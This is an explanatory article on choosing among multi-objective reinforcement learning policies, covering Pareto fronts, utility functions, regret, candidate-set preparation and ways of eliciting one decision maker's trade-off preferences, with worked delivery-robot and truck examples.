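# Choosing among learned policies by asking one decision maker about trade-offs

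## The problem: many trained policies and one person who must choose

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to act by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and training changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that determines what the program does in each situation.

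A single reward number per step suits a board game, where only winning counts. Practical tasks usually have several goals, which tend to conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam operator who wants to store water for the irrigation season but also keep the lake low enough that it does not flood its shores. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives a separate reward for each goal. Training can then produce many policies, each with a different compromise between the goals, and the rewards alone do not determine which is best.

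The decision maker is the person whose preferences determine which policy goes into use. As Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front*, a committee or a city council can also fill this role. A committee has to reconcile its members' preferences before it can choose. With one person, the difficulty is finding out what that person wants, which few people can write down as a formula.

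### Policies as lists of scores

In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained a simulated truck to drive on a three-lane highway. At every step the truck receives a vector reward, which is a list with one number per objective. The safety number is the journey's revenue if the truck arrives and a penalty if it crashes. The other two are the costs of the driver's time and of energy, both negative.

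Adding up these lists over a whole run, and averaging over many runs, gives the policy's value vector: its expected result on each objective. In symbols,

V = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward vectors at successive steps, E stands for the average over everything left to chance, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula is the one from ordinary reinforcement learning, except that V is now a list.

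An invented delivery robot has two objectives, speed and battery saving, each scored from 0 to 1. Training has produced six policies with these value vectors (speed, battery saving): A (0.95, 0.20), B (0.85, 0.50), C (0.65, 0.70), D (0.40, 0.85), E (0.10, 0.95) and F (0.74, 0.59). The conflict between these objectives is familiar in robotics. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the example of a preference that changes with circumstances, since fast movement may be preferable when energy is abundant and careful movement when it is scarce.

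Some policies can be compared without knowing the decision maker's preferences. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A seventh policy at (0.60, 0.65) would score worse than C on both objectives, so the company could delete it without asking anyone. In the order A, B, F, C, D, E, each policy saves more battery than the one before it but is slower, so none of the six dominates another. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that no other available policy dominates. All six belong to it, so dominance can't be used to choose between any two of them.

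### Turning a list into one number

Ranking A against B requires a utility function, which turns a value vector into a single number that is higher when the decision maker likes the result more. The usual minimal assumption is that this function is monotonic, meaning that an improvement on one objective, with no loss on the others, never lowers the utility. This assumption only justifies discarding dominated policies.

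A much stronger assumption is linear utility, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so for the robot one number w, the weight on speed, describes the whole preference:

utility = w × speed + (1 − w) × battery saving

| Policy | Speed | Battery saving | Linear utility | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.75w | above 0.75 |
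| B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.35w | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| F | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.59 + 0.15w | never |
| C | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.05w | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 − 0.45w | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.85w | below 0.25 |

Each boundary is the value of w at which two neighbouring policies tie. Moving from A to B loses 0.10 of speed and gains 0.30 of battery saving, so B is better if 0.10w is less than 0.30(1 − w), that is, if w is below 0.75. Moving from B to C loses 0.20 of speed and gains 0.20 of battery saving, so the boundary is 0.5. From C to D the robot loses 0.25 and gains 0.15 (boundary 0.375), and from D to E it loses 0.30 and gains 0.10 (boundary 0.25).

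F never scores highest. It beats B only when w is below 0.45 and beats C only when w is above 0.55, and no weight satisfies both. It comes closest at w = 0.5, where it scores 0.665 and both B and C score 0.675.

Yet a sensible person could want F. Suppose the robot needs a speed score of 0.70 to meet its delivery times and a battery score of 0.55 to finish a shift without recharging. Of the six policies, only F meets both requirements. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes threshold utility functions like this one for cases where an objective must reach some minimum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), the source of much of this vocabulary, gives an older example with the same structure. A mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or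 a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients, even though no pair of weights would select it.

The number of policies worth keeping therefore depends on what we assume about the decision maker. A coverage set contains a best policy for every preference the decision maker might have, within a stated class. Policies A to E are enough for linear utility functions (such a set is called a convex coverage set), but F is also needed if the class includes every monotonic utility function.

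Regret is the utility of the best available policy minus the utility of the selected one. For a decision maker with linear utility and w = 0.6, the best policy is B, with a utility of 0.71. Selecting C, with a utility of 0.67, gives a regret of 0.04, and selecting E gives a regret of 0.27. For the person with the two thresholds, suppose a policy's utility is 1 if it meets both and 0 otherwise. Selecting F then gives no regret, and selecting any policy from A to E gives a regret of 1. A procedure that assumes linear utility will select one of those five for this person, however carefully it estimates the weight.

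Instead of using F, the robot could draw lots each morning, following B with probability 0.45 and C with probability 0.55. The average result is (0.74, 0.61), which dominates F. Roijers and colleagues show that if such mixtures are acceptable, the policies that are best under linear utility are enough to build an optimal policy for any monotonic utility function. But the robot still follows either B or C for the whole day. If each day's result is close to that policy's average, the robot misses the battery limit on B days and the speed limit on C days.

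Whether the mixture is good depends on whether the decision maker cares about the average over many runs or about each individual run. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter, who can accept an occasional late arrival if the employer has flexible hours, but needs every journey to be on time if the employer fines each late arrival. They add that patients would probably object to a random choice of drug. The distinction disappears if utility is linear, which is one attraction of assuming linearity. If utility has thresholds, the distinction can change which policy is best, so it is worth asking the decision maker early which of the two matters.

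### Why not just assume the weights?

In practice, engineers usually assume some weights, train a policy, watch the result and adjust. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this trial and error nearly universal among expert practitioners, and warns that small changes in the weights can produce drastically different behaviour after retraining. The robot has the same problem on a small scale. Between w = 0.49 and w = 0.51, the best policy changes from C to B and the speed score jumps from 0.65 to 0.85, but between 0.51 and 0.74 nothing changes. An engineer who raises the weight a little and sees no effect therefore learns almost nothing about where the next jump is.

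Hayes and colleagues object to this workflow on several grounds. It inspects only a few of the possible compromises, so an acceptable result may be far from the best one. They cite a study of a wet clutch, a device that has to engage quickly and smoothly, which got acceptable results with a single reward. A later study tried several utility functions and found better policies. Their other main objection is that an engineer who fixes the weights for a reservoir has to guess what the government wants, which they do not think an engineer should do. The engineer also has to guess how the weights will translate into behaviour.

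If the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is right, using several rewards is an unnecessary complication. The hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward can capture everything we mean by goals. Roijers and colleagues answer that even if a suitable single reward exists, somebody has to specify it, which can be impossible, infeasible or undesirable. They seem right to focus on specification, because the hypothesis may well hold for a person whose preferences are fully known, but it is no use for learning those preferences.

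Sometimes there is no need to ask the decision maker about trade-offs, because market prices supply the weights. If a mine's objectives are kilograms of different minerals, linear utility with those weights is exactly right. The truck comes close to this case because Pathare and colleagues express all three of its objectives in money. Other trade-offs have no price, or only a contrived one. Roijers and colleagues imagine a new railway line that speeds up travel but spoils a view. An economist could estimate the loss from falling house prices, but the decision maker would then have to accept a hypothetical exchange rate. Choosing among actual alternatives can be much easier, so decision analysts have long presented the alternatives first. Rădulescu and colleagues make the same point about a seriously ill patient, who would find it very hard to say in advance how much chance of a cure would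 offset how many side effects.

The difficulty also arises outside reinforcement learning. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) make the same complaint about fixing weights up front in tasks such as configuring a computer or planning delivery routes. They instead ask users which of two candidate solutions they prefer.

Osika and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often work out their preferences as they choose, and that the result depends on context. This is a good reason to show the decision maker real options. But it is also a problem for the whole approach, which assumes that the person already has a utility function and that the questions only uncover it. If the person forms part of it while answering, different questions might have produced a different result.

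### Before, after or during training

Asking *before* training takes the least computation. With a known linear utility function, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning and one policy is enough. But the person has to answer before seeing what is achievable. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011), a paper from the older field of multi-objective optimisation, identifies this as the weakness of the approach. Someone might ask the delivery robot for 0.90 on both scores, which no policy achieves. Knowing the preference in advance also doesn't make training easy if the preference involves thresholds, because standard methods split the long-run value into the reward now plus the value of what follows, and a threshold on the total does not split that way.

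Asking *after* training shifts work from the person to the computer, which has to produce a whole coverage set so that the person can choose among existing policies. The extra computation may be modest. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single neural network can take the parameters of the utility function as an input and reuse experience from one setting for another. Pathare and colleagues train their truck policy this way, and it can switch between driving styles without retraining. The person can also change their mind without further training if the system works like the one in *Adaptive Alignment* (2024), which responds to new preferences by switching to another policy in a fixed set.

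Asking the decision maker after the policies are trained is difficult because there are so many to choose from. Osika and colleagues put the number of solutions for a problem with five objectives on the order of hundreds, and they consider even three or four objectives enough to overwhelm someone trying to analyse the trade-offs. Nobody can reliably pick the best from hundreds of value vectors, so some method has to decide which few to ask about.

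Asking *during* training shows the person which trade-offs are achievable and lets the computer focus on policies that person might want. A recent example is *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026), in which the decision maker compares pairs of solutions between updates to a model of their preferences. However, the person has to be available while the computer works, and the resulting policies may not suit anyone else.

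Asking after training looks like the natural choice for a robot that will run for years under one manager, if there is spare computing time beforehand. The case for asking during training gets stronger as training takes more computation and the number of objectives grows, because a full coverage set may then be impractical to compute.

### How selection became a phase of its own

Choosing from a finished set of solutions was a standard option in multi-objective optimisation before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it. In their 2013 survey, Roijers and colleagues treat this choice as a separate phase. A planning or learning phase produces the policies, someone picks one in the selection phase, and the system follows it in the execution phase.

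The selection phase depends on what is known about the weights on the objectives. Consider a public transport system that has to limit both travel time and pollution. If the only unknown is the price of pollution credits, which changes daily, selection is a calculation that uses the day's price to find the policy with the highest utility. This is called the unknown weights scenario. In the decision support scenario, nobody can ever state the weights, and the users choose a policy according to their unstated preferences. When the weights are known from the start, there is no selection phase.

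This division rests on what they call the utility-based approach. Roijers and colleagues start from the fact that one policy will eventually run, and that somebody will have picked it, explicitly or not, for its utility. The set of policies worth computing then follows from what is known about the utility function and which policies are permissible. Much earlier work instead took it as an axiom that the solution to a multi-objective problem is the Pareto front. Rădulescu and colleagues describe the utility-based approach as reasoning backwards, from execution through selection to the output the learning algorithm must produce. For the robot, the set contains five policies if the manager's utility is linear or if drawing lots is acceptable, and six otherwise.

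On this view, selection is half of the problem, but researchers did not treat it that way. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) complained that the field concentrated on producing coverage sets and that choosing a policy from them was "under-studied" and typically left open. They argued that a poor selection method can undo the benefit of a good set, and they tested several ways of questioning people about their preferences. Three years later, the practical guide by Hayes and colleagues made designing a selection method the last of five steps in building a multi-objective system, while allowing for a return to earlier steps. For example, officials who inspect a city's traffic policies on a map may find high pollution around a school and realise that they need a separate objective for places like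 that.

The complaint still held in 2023, when a review by Osika and colleagues found no standard procedure for a decision maker to explore a set of solutions and choose one. Diederik Roijers co-wrote that review, the 2013 survey and the 2018 paper, so the three are not independent, but others describe much the same situation. According to Mone and colleagues, earlier work in multi-objective reinforcement learning has mostly been about approximating the Pareto front. *TREX* (2026), which proposes a way to explain the trade-offs inside a policy, reports that users typically choose by looking at the scores and that few explanation methods exist to help them.

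## Preparing the candidate policies and showing them to the decision maker

The delivery robot example started with six policies already prepared. In a real project, someone has to train the candidates, check their scores and decide what to show the manager before asking the first question. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later, because the manager can't choose a policy that is missing from the set, however many questions they answer.

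### Producing the set

The simplest method is to pick several weight vectors (lists with one weight per objective) and run ordinary reinforcement learning once for each. Any training algorithm will do, but each run uses nothing the others learned. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, tried a method of this kind on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine balances the value of a treasure against the fuel needed to reach it. The separate runs found only the two extremes of the problem's ten undominated outcomes, because the eight in between, like policy F, are never best under linear utility. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and Reymond and colleagues dropped the method from tests with more than five objectives because it required too much computation.

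Choosing the weights well saves many runs. Suppose the robot's engineers have trained only A (using a weight of 1 on speed) and E (using 0). These two tie at a weight of about 0.47, where both score 0.55. Under linear utility, the largest possible gain from one more policy is always at a tie, so the next run should use 0.47. It produces C, which scores 0.68. Now A and C tie at a weight of 0.625, and C and E tie at about 0.31. Runs at those two weights produce B and D, so five runs have found all five policies that are best for some weight. This is the idea behind linear support, which Pathare and colleagues use to guide the training of their truck. They can't know how much a new run would gain, so they estimate it from what the system has already learned.

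Another approach trains a population of policies side by side. Mone and colleagues do this for two simulated robots, giving each policy its own weight vector, and end up with 80 policies for one robot and 160 for the other. An evolution-based method that Reymond and colleagues tested can generate any number of policies, but each new policy must be run to find its scores. According to *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), updating a population becomes inefficient when the designer wants many closely spaced compromises or has many objectives.

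Much recent work trains a single network like the truck's, which takes the weights as an input. Reymond and colleagues instead give the network a target, which is the total the decision maker wants on each objective. Their training method labels each step of a recorded run with the totals the run went on to collect and the number of steps it had left. The network learns to predict which action was taken, given the situation and those labels. To find better policies, the method takes an undominated result, raises the target on one objective a little, and records what happens when the network is given the new target. Because the method doesn't use weights, it can find compromises like F. In its best run, it recovered all ten outcomes in Deep Sea Treasure.

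Reymond and colleagues measure what a set lacks with the ε-indicator. For each point on the true front, they find the closest point in the set and take the largest difference between the two on any objective. The indicator is the largest of these differences over the whole front. If the robot's set contained A to E but not F, the indicator would be 0.11, because B and C each differ from F by 0.11 on one objective. In Deep Sea Treasure, the conditioned network averaged 0.04 and the separate runs averaged 0.67. Researchers can calculate the indicator only for test problems whose true front is known. It also limits regret only if utility changes gradually, so it does not limit regret for the manager with two thresholds.

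Liu and colleagues object that different weight vectors can push a single network's parameters in conflicting directions. They train a hypernetwork, which takes the weights as input and outputs the parameters of a separate policy network. Since its output can be unstable during training, they blend it with ordinary parameters shared by all the weight vectors. The newest conditioned system, presented in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also accepts a written preference such as "run economically". However, its training descriptions come from fixed templates filled in from the weights, not from people.

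A conditioned network contains a policy for every possible setting of its input, so someone has to make a list of candidates by trying a range of settings.

### What a real candidate set looks like

Pathare and colleagues ran their trained truck at 500 evenly spaced weight vectors, with five simulated journeys of about three kilometres for each. They threw out every policy that crashed, because a truck that crashes early has used little energy and driver time and therefore looks cheap. Then they removed the policies that others dominated on energy cost and driver cost. This left 19 policies on an empty road, 22 in medium traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. Five of them show what can go wrong (the ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how far an average from so few journeys may be off):

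| Traffic | Journeys completed | Energy cost (€) | Driver cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 0.20 ± 0.10 | 2.78 ± 0.00 |
| None | 5 of 5 | 1.63 ± 0.02 | 2.20 ± 0.03 |
| Medium | 3 of 5 | 1.24 ± 0.33 | 2.41 ± 0.18 |
| Medium | 3 of 5 | 1.25 ± 0.32 | 2.39 ± 0.15 |
| Medium | 5 of 5 | 1.78 ± 0.04 | 2.15 ± 0.06 |

The two policies for the empty road are next to each other on the front, with no policy between €0.20 and €1.63 of energy. The simulation stops any truck that hasn't arrived after 200 steps, so all the trucks that are too slow have nearly the same driver cost. Among those trucks, the ones that use the least energy dominate the rest, which leaves a gap in the middle of the front.

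The policy that costs €0.20 covers less than 400 metres and never arrives. No haulage company would want it, but a dominance check can't remove it because hardly any other policy uses less energy. The money values rule it out, since a completed journey earns €4.41 and costs at least about €3.74, while the truck that never arrives costs €2.98 and earns nothing. If the objectives had no prices, whoever prepares the candidate set would need to impose a minimum arrival rate.

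In medium traffic, many of the policies in the middle of the front complete only one to three of the five journeys. An energy cost of €1.24 for such a policy is an average over journeys that arrived and journeys that didn't, and perhaps no single journey cost close to that. The decision maker needs to see the arrival rate next to the averages, because otherwise €1.24 looks like a compromise between €0.20 and €1.78.

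Five journeys are also too few to rank these policies. The two policies that completed three of the five journeys differ in cost by one or two cents, with standard errors of up to 33 cents, so asking someone to choose between them on cost would be pointless. Even a perfect record proves little, because a policy that arrives in 70% of journeys has a 17% chance of arriving in all five tests, and one that crashes in 10% of journeys has a 59% chance of passing the crash filter.

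### Choosing and scaling the objectives

The engineers first list the objectives. The scores won't reflect any objective they leave out, but each one they add makes the policies harder to compare. Zintgraf and colleagues' traffic project with the city of Amsterdam used 11 objectives, more than most people can weigh at a glance, to measure delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic.

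The next step is to put the objectives on fixed scales, because a weight is an exchange rate between units and means nothing unless the units are fixed. With a weight of 0.45 on speed, the delivery robot's best policy is C, with a utility of 0.678 against 0.658 for B. If an engineer then redefines the battery score so that every value is halved, nothing about the robot changes, and the manager still gives speed a weight of 0.45. But B now has a utility of 0.520 and C only 0.485, so the software selects B. To express the same trade-off as before, the manager would have to lower the weight on speed to about 0.29.

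A common fix is to rescale each objective so that the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1. This makes the exchange rate depend on which policies are in the set. Suppose the manager gives speed a weight of 0.48 on such a scale. With all six policies present, C has the highest utility. If someone deletes E for being too slow, the ends of both scales move and B has the highest utility instead, although the manager never wanted E. It is safer to set the ends of each scale before training and not change them afterward.

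The truck's costs are in euros, so equal weights add them up. Rescaling each cost to a range of 0 to 1 would distort that sum. Across the undominated policies for the empty road, energy cost varies by €2.19 and driver cost by only €0.99, so equal weights on the rescaled costs would treat a euro of driver cost as worth about 2.2 euros of energy cost.

Asking for comparisons avoids much of the scaling problem. If the manager compares B with C in minutes per delivery and recharges per shift, the answer does not depend on how the software scales the scores. The software can then estimate weights on any scale, provided it applies them on the same scale.

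### Removing policies and reporting errors

Removing dominated policies can shrink the set considerably. Zintgraf and colleagues simulated 256 settings of the traffic controls in Amsterdam, averaged ten runs of each, and had 75 left after this step.

Noise makes the step less reliable. The robot policy at (0.60, 0.65) is worse than C by 0.05 on both objectives. If each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.05, C has about a 42% chance of not appearing to dominate it. A good policy can also be removed because a rival scored well by chance. The remaining policies' scores will tend to be too high, since some were kept partly because of chance. Running these policies again on fresh test journeys, and showing only the new results, removes most of this bias.

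The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of test runs, so cutting the truck's standard error from 33 cents to about 3 cents would take some 500 journeys instead of five. That is practical for a few finalists but perhaps not for 500 weight vectors. Where the right answer can be calculated, it is a useful check on the whole set of policies. For the empty road, Pathare and colleagues calculated that the cheapest constant speed costs €3.68 per trip, close to the €3.74 of their best policy.

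Repeating the training would show a different kind of error, which more test journeys can't reveal. Mone and colleagues took their policies from a single training run and note that another run would have found different policies, and therefore a different front.

### Real options or invented ones

Once the set is ready, it is natural to ask the decision maker about the policies in it. Zintgraf and colleagues argue for showing people only achievable options because invented ones could bias them, raise unrealistic expectations and waste their time. Their software does use two impossible options internally, but the person never sees them. One combines the best value found on every objective and the other combines the worst, and the software treats every real policy as falling between them.

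Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, also draw their questions and recommendation from the same finite set of rules, which are for allocating scarce hospital beds to COVID-19 patients. They point out that the usual goal is to make a good recommendation, which may not require knowing the person's utility function exactly.

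Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, instead ask about invented outcome profiles that current policies need not achieve. They want a utility function that still applies when changes in donor supply, patients or medical practice alter what a transplant system can achieve. They also plan to train a new policy to fit that function, so there is no fixed set to choose from. Their method picks profiles for which the squares of the scaled scores add up to 1, so no profile dominates another and every question involves a trade-off. But this doesn't ensure that the profiles are realistic. For the delivery robot, the method could offer (0.71, 0.71), which is better than C on both objectives but which the company can't supply.

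The robot example also shows what invented options can add. When the manager chooses between two policies, the choice reveals whether the manager's weight is above or below the weight at which the two tie. The six policies make 15 pairs, and none of them ties at a weight between 0.65 and 0.75. This doesn't matter for choosing among the six, since B is best throughout that range. But suppose the company later trains a policy G at (0.90, 0.38), which is better than B for weights above about 0.71. If the manager's weight is between 0.65 and 0.75, the company can't tell from the old answers whether the manager should switch to G. Asking about an invented pair such as (0.85, 0.30) and (0.70, 0.65), which ties at exactly 0.70, would have narrowed the range by showing which side of 0.70 the weight is on.

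If the set of policies won't change, Zintgraf and colleagues have the better case, because a question that can't affect the selection wastes the person's time. If the company expects to retrain, some invented options are worth including, preferably ones close to what is achievable. Extreme options are riskier because the software has to assume that the person's utility function has the same form at those extremes. A manager with two thresholds might give sensible answers about extreme profiles that cause a linear model to misestimate the manager's preferences around F.

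### Outcomes or single decisions

Researchers also disagree about whether to ask about results at all. Earlier work on organ allocation often asked people which of two patients should receive an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. They think people should say what the system ought to achieve in the long run, and a computer should work out which decisions achieve it. They add that answers about individual patients don't provide an objective for training a policy. Supporters of the older approach can point out that it informed the scoring system that the United States now uses to allocate lungs.

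The argument for showing outcomes is strong when each decision has distant consequences. Suppose the robot's manager has to say whether the robot should take a steep short cut at 3 p.m. with 40% of its battery left. The answer depends on how many deliveries remain and how likely a recharge is, which training was supposed to work out. The manager can compare B with C without predicting either.

However, people can care about the decisions themselves. A doctor might accept the average results of an allocation policy and still refuse to let it pass over a patient because of where that patient lives. Asking about single decisions is a good way to discover such objections. Johnston and colleagues describe the Moral Machine, a large online experiment that asked people how self-driving cars should act in ethical dilemmas. People's answers conflicted with guidelines proposed by a German government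 commission. Objections like these are better treated as limits that every candidate policy must respect than as another weight in a sum. It seems sensible to establish the limits first and then ask the decision maker about the outcomes of the policies that meet them.

### What to put on the screen

A manager will understand minutes per delivery more easily than a speed score of 0.65. The software can calculate with scores from 0 to 1 as long as it converts them back for display. Zilberstein and colleagues do this in their transplant study, where a table shows each objective in its own units, the yearly total and the difference between the two options. For example, it translates a rise in one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4% into 692 fewer deaths a year. People may react more strongly to 692 deaths than to 14 percentage points, so the designer should present all the objectives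 the same way, with a yearly total for every one or for none.

Some policies are simple enough to show as rules. For example, hospitals can admit patients in order of arrival, by a points score for disease severity, or by the predicted probability of death. A doctor can read such a rule and object to it on principle, but can't tell from it how many people will die, so the decision maker should see the outcomes as well. Most policies from reinforcement learning are neural networks, which have no readable rule. Designers can restrict training to forms that people can follow, such as decision trees, though this limits how complex the policy can be.

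For a neural network, the most direct alternative is a recording of the policy at work. Few people will watch recordings of 80 policies, so somebody has to choose which ones to show.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

In their work on this choice, Mone and colleagues start from the fact that two policies can have nearly the same value vector but behave very differently. They illustrate this with Left–Right Deep Sea Treasure, a version of the submarine problem with treasures on both sides of the starting point and two objectives, treasure and time. Neighbouring policies on the Pareto front may head in opposite directions. If the left side belongs to a hostile country, this difference matters more than any difference in their scores. Ideally, the designer would have made it an objective, but designers often don't know in advance what will matter.

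They call the general problem objective–behaviour misalignment. A set of policies has this problem if policies with similar scores often behave differently (or the reverse), and if the ratio between distance in score and distance in behaviour varies a lot from pair to pair.

To compare how the policies behave, Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each one. An encoder, a neural network trained to place similar runs close together, compresses each run into three numbers. Averaging these over the 50 runs gives each policy a single point in a "behaviour space", and the distance between two points indicates how differently the policies act. The encoder receives only the situations and actions in each run, not the rewards.

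Two summary measures then compare the neighbourhoods in the two spaces. Continuity looks at each policy's k nearest neighbours by score, with k set to 2, and checks whether they are also among its k nearest by behaviour. For N policies it is

continuity = 1 − 2 / [N k (2N − 3k − 1)] × (sum of penalties)

where a score neighbour that ranks r-th by behaviour adds a penalty of r − k if r is greater than k. For example, if one of a policy's two nearest neighbours by score is only its fifth nearest by behaviour, the penalty is 3. Trustworthiness is the same calculation with the two spaces swapped. Values near 1 mean that neighbours in one space are also neighbours in the other. Low continuity is the more worrying result for a decision maker, because it means that apparent near-duplicates act differently.

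Averages can hide individual pairs, so a scatter plot also shows each pair of neighbouring policies on the front as a point. The horizontal axis is their distance in score, and the vertical axis is their distance in behaviour. The pairs to inspect are in the upper left, close in score but far apart in behaviour.

In the Left–Right problem, trustworthiness and continuity were both about 0.5. In a control version with the treasures along a single smooth curve, they were 0.99 and 1.00. The grid is simple enough that Mone and colleagues could also describe behaviour by hand, by counting moves left, right and down, and this gave similar results. In the control problem, every pair of neighbours should be equally far apart in behaviour, but the encoder's distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55.

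The larger tests used two simulated robots that control their joints continuously. HalfCheetah runs, with objectives for speed and energy use. Hopper has one leg and is rewarded for moving forward, jumping high and using little effort.

| Problem | Policies | Trustworthiness | Continuity | Behaviour distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 80 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0 to 0.3 |
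| Hopper | 160 | 0.945 | 0.951 | 0 to 2 |

Mone and colleagues watched five runs of each policy in the pairs that the scatter plot had flagged. In HalfCheetah they could hardly see a difference, which fits the small distances. In Hopper the difference was obvious. Policy 50 throws its torso forward with large, abrupt movements, while policy 51, its neighbour on the front, stays more upright and moves smoothly. Several other flagged pairs showed the same contrast. A company that wanted to avoid wear on the joints or damage to a load would care a great deal about this difference, but the continuity of 0.951 does not reflect it, and both sets look safe by the summary measures alone.

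These results make a good case for looking beyond the value vectors, but they are a less convincing test of the method. The researchers watched the recordings themselves, knowing which pairs the plot had flagged. A stronger test would mix flagged and unflagged pairs and ask strangers to rate the differences. The distances also depend on the encoder, which the researchers tuned by hand, and two simpler encoders gave less stable distances. With three or more objectives, policies along the front have no natural order, so the list of neighbouring pairs depends on a rough rule and may miss some.

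The method can't determine whether a difference matters, and Mone and colleagues leave that to people. If the decision maker cares about smooth movement, the best response is to add an objective for it and score the policies again. This is also a reason to store dominated policies instead of deleting them, since one that is slightly worse on the original objectives may be the best available once smoothness is scored. At the least, someone should watch the selected policy and its close neighbours before it goes into use.

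### Explaining where a trade-off comes from

Recordings show what a policy does, but it can be hard to see which parts of its behaviour produce its scores. *TREX* is a method for identifying those parts. It takes a policy trained for many weight vectors, fixes one of those vectors and records 25 runs. It cuts the runs into 20-step pieces and groups similar pieces into clusters. It then trains one copy of the policy on all the pieces, and further copies that each leave out one cluster. If leaving out a cluster raises one objective and lowers another, that behaviour probably helped set the trade-off.

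The clearest result is for HalfCheetah with equal weights on speed and energy saving. One cluster showed small, slow hops on video, and the copy trained without it scored 34% higher on speed and 15% lower on energy saving. Leaving out a different cluster, with long, fast strides, lowered speed by 29% and raised energy saving by 11%. A manager could understand that the policy mixes short hops with long strides, and that the mixture determines the compromise between speed and energy saving.

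The method explains less in other cases. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, leaving out any one of six clusters changed each score by less than 5%. For a four-legged robot rewarded for distance in two directions, leaving out the pieces with fast diagonal movement lowered both scores by 13 to 14%. Fast diagonal movement helps with both objectives, so this result doesn't explain the trade-off between them.

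Copying the policy is the least reliable step. For a swimming robot with equal weights, the full copy scored 23% lower on speed than the original policy. Leaving out clusters changed the copy's speed by between 26% and 68%, so the smaller effects are about as large as the copying error. The results also have no error estimates. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs a new copy for every cluster at every weight vector. With three clusters each, 80 candidates would require 320 training runs, including the full copies, so the method is practical only for the last two or three candidates.

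Neither TREX nor the work on misalignment included a test with decision makers. People, including the two traffic experts in Amsterdam, have used simpler displays to choose policies. The experts called the software useful, but that study compared ways of asking questions, not ways of showing the options. A direct test would give one group only the scores and another the scores with recordings of the flagged pairs, then let everyone watch the policy they chose. If people in the first group changed their minds more often, the recordings would be worth the extra time.

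## Choosing what kind of question to ask

Question formats differ in how much one answer reveals and how much effort it takes. Suppose the delivery robot's manager has linear utility with a weight of 0.6 on speed and answers every question consistently. The software knows only that the weight is between 0 and 1. Here is what it could work out from a single answer:

| Question | Manager's answer | Possible weight on speed |
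|---|---|---|
| Which objective matters more? | Speed | above 0.5 |
| Is B or C better? | B | above 0.5 |
| Which policy is best, which are good and which are poor? | B; then F, C and A; then D and E | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| What are the best three, in order? | B, F, C | 0.55 to 0.625 |
| What is the order of all six? | B, F, C, A, D, E | 0.55 to 0.625 |
| How much more battery saving would make C as good as B? | 0.10 | exactly 0.6 |

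Ranking all six policies doesn't narrow the range of possible weights any further than ranking the best three. The company also doesn't need the exact figure in the last row, since B is the best policy for any weight between 0.5 and 0.75. People make mistakes and take longer over harder questions, so the format that is most informative in theory may not be the best one to use.

### Scores and pairwise choices

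The obvious approach is to ask the manager to score each policy from 0 to 100. The software can't infer trade-offs from one score, because it doesn't know how the manager uses the scale, but three scores can be enough. If the manager gives B 71, C 67 and E 44, only a weight of 0.6 fits. If the manager is in a good mood and gives C 70 instead, the estimate falls to about 0.52, close to the point where C becomes the best policy.

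Zintgraf and colleagues decided against scores for similar reasons. They cite research suggesting that numbers are an unnatural way to express a preference and that people's scores change with their mood, which even the weather may affect. People find comparisons easier and answer them more consistently over time.

Cruder ratings are still useful when there are many options. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with pairwise comparisons. Early on, a comparison may be between two poor options, so a few quick ratings are better for finding promising ones. Later, when the remaining options are close in quality, comparisons separate them better. Goldberger and Rudi tested this only in simulation, and their method pools many evaluators, who may mean different things by a thumbs-up. This inconsistency is less of a problem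 with one decision maker, who could quickly reject most of 80 policies and then compare the rest.

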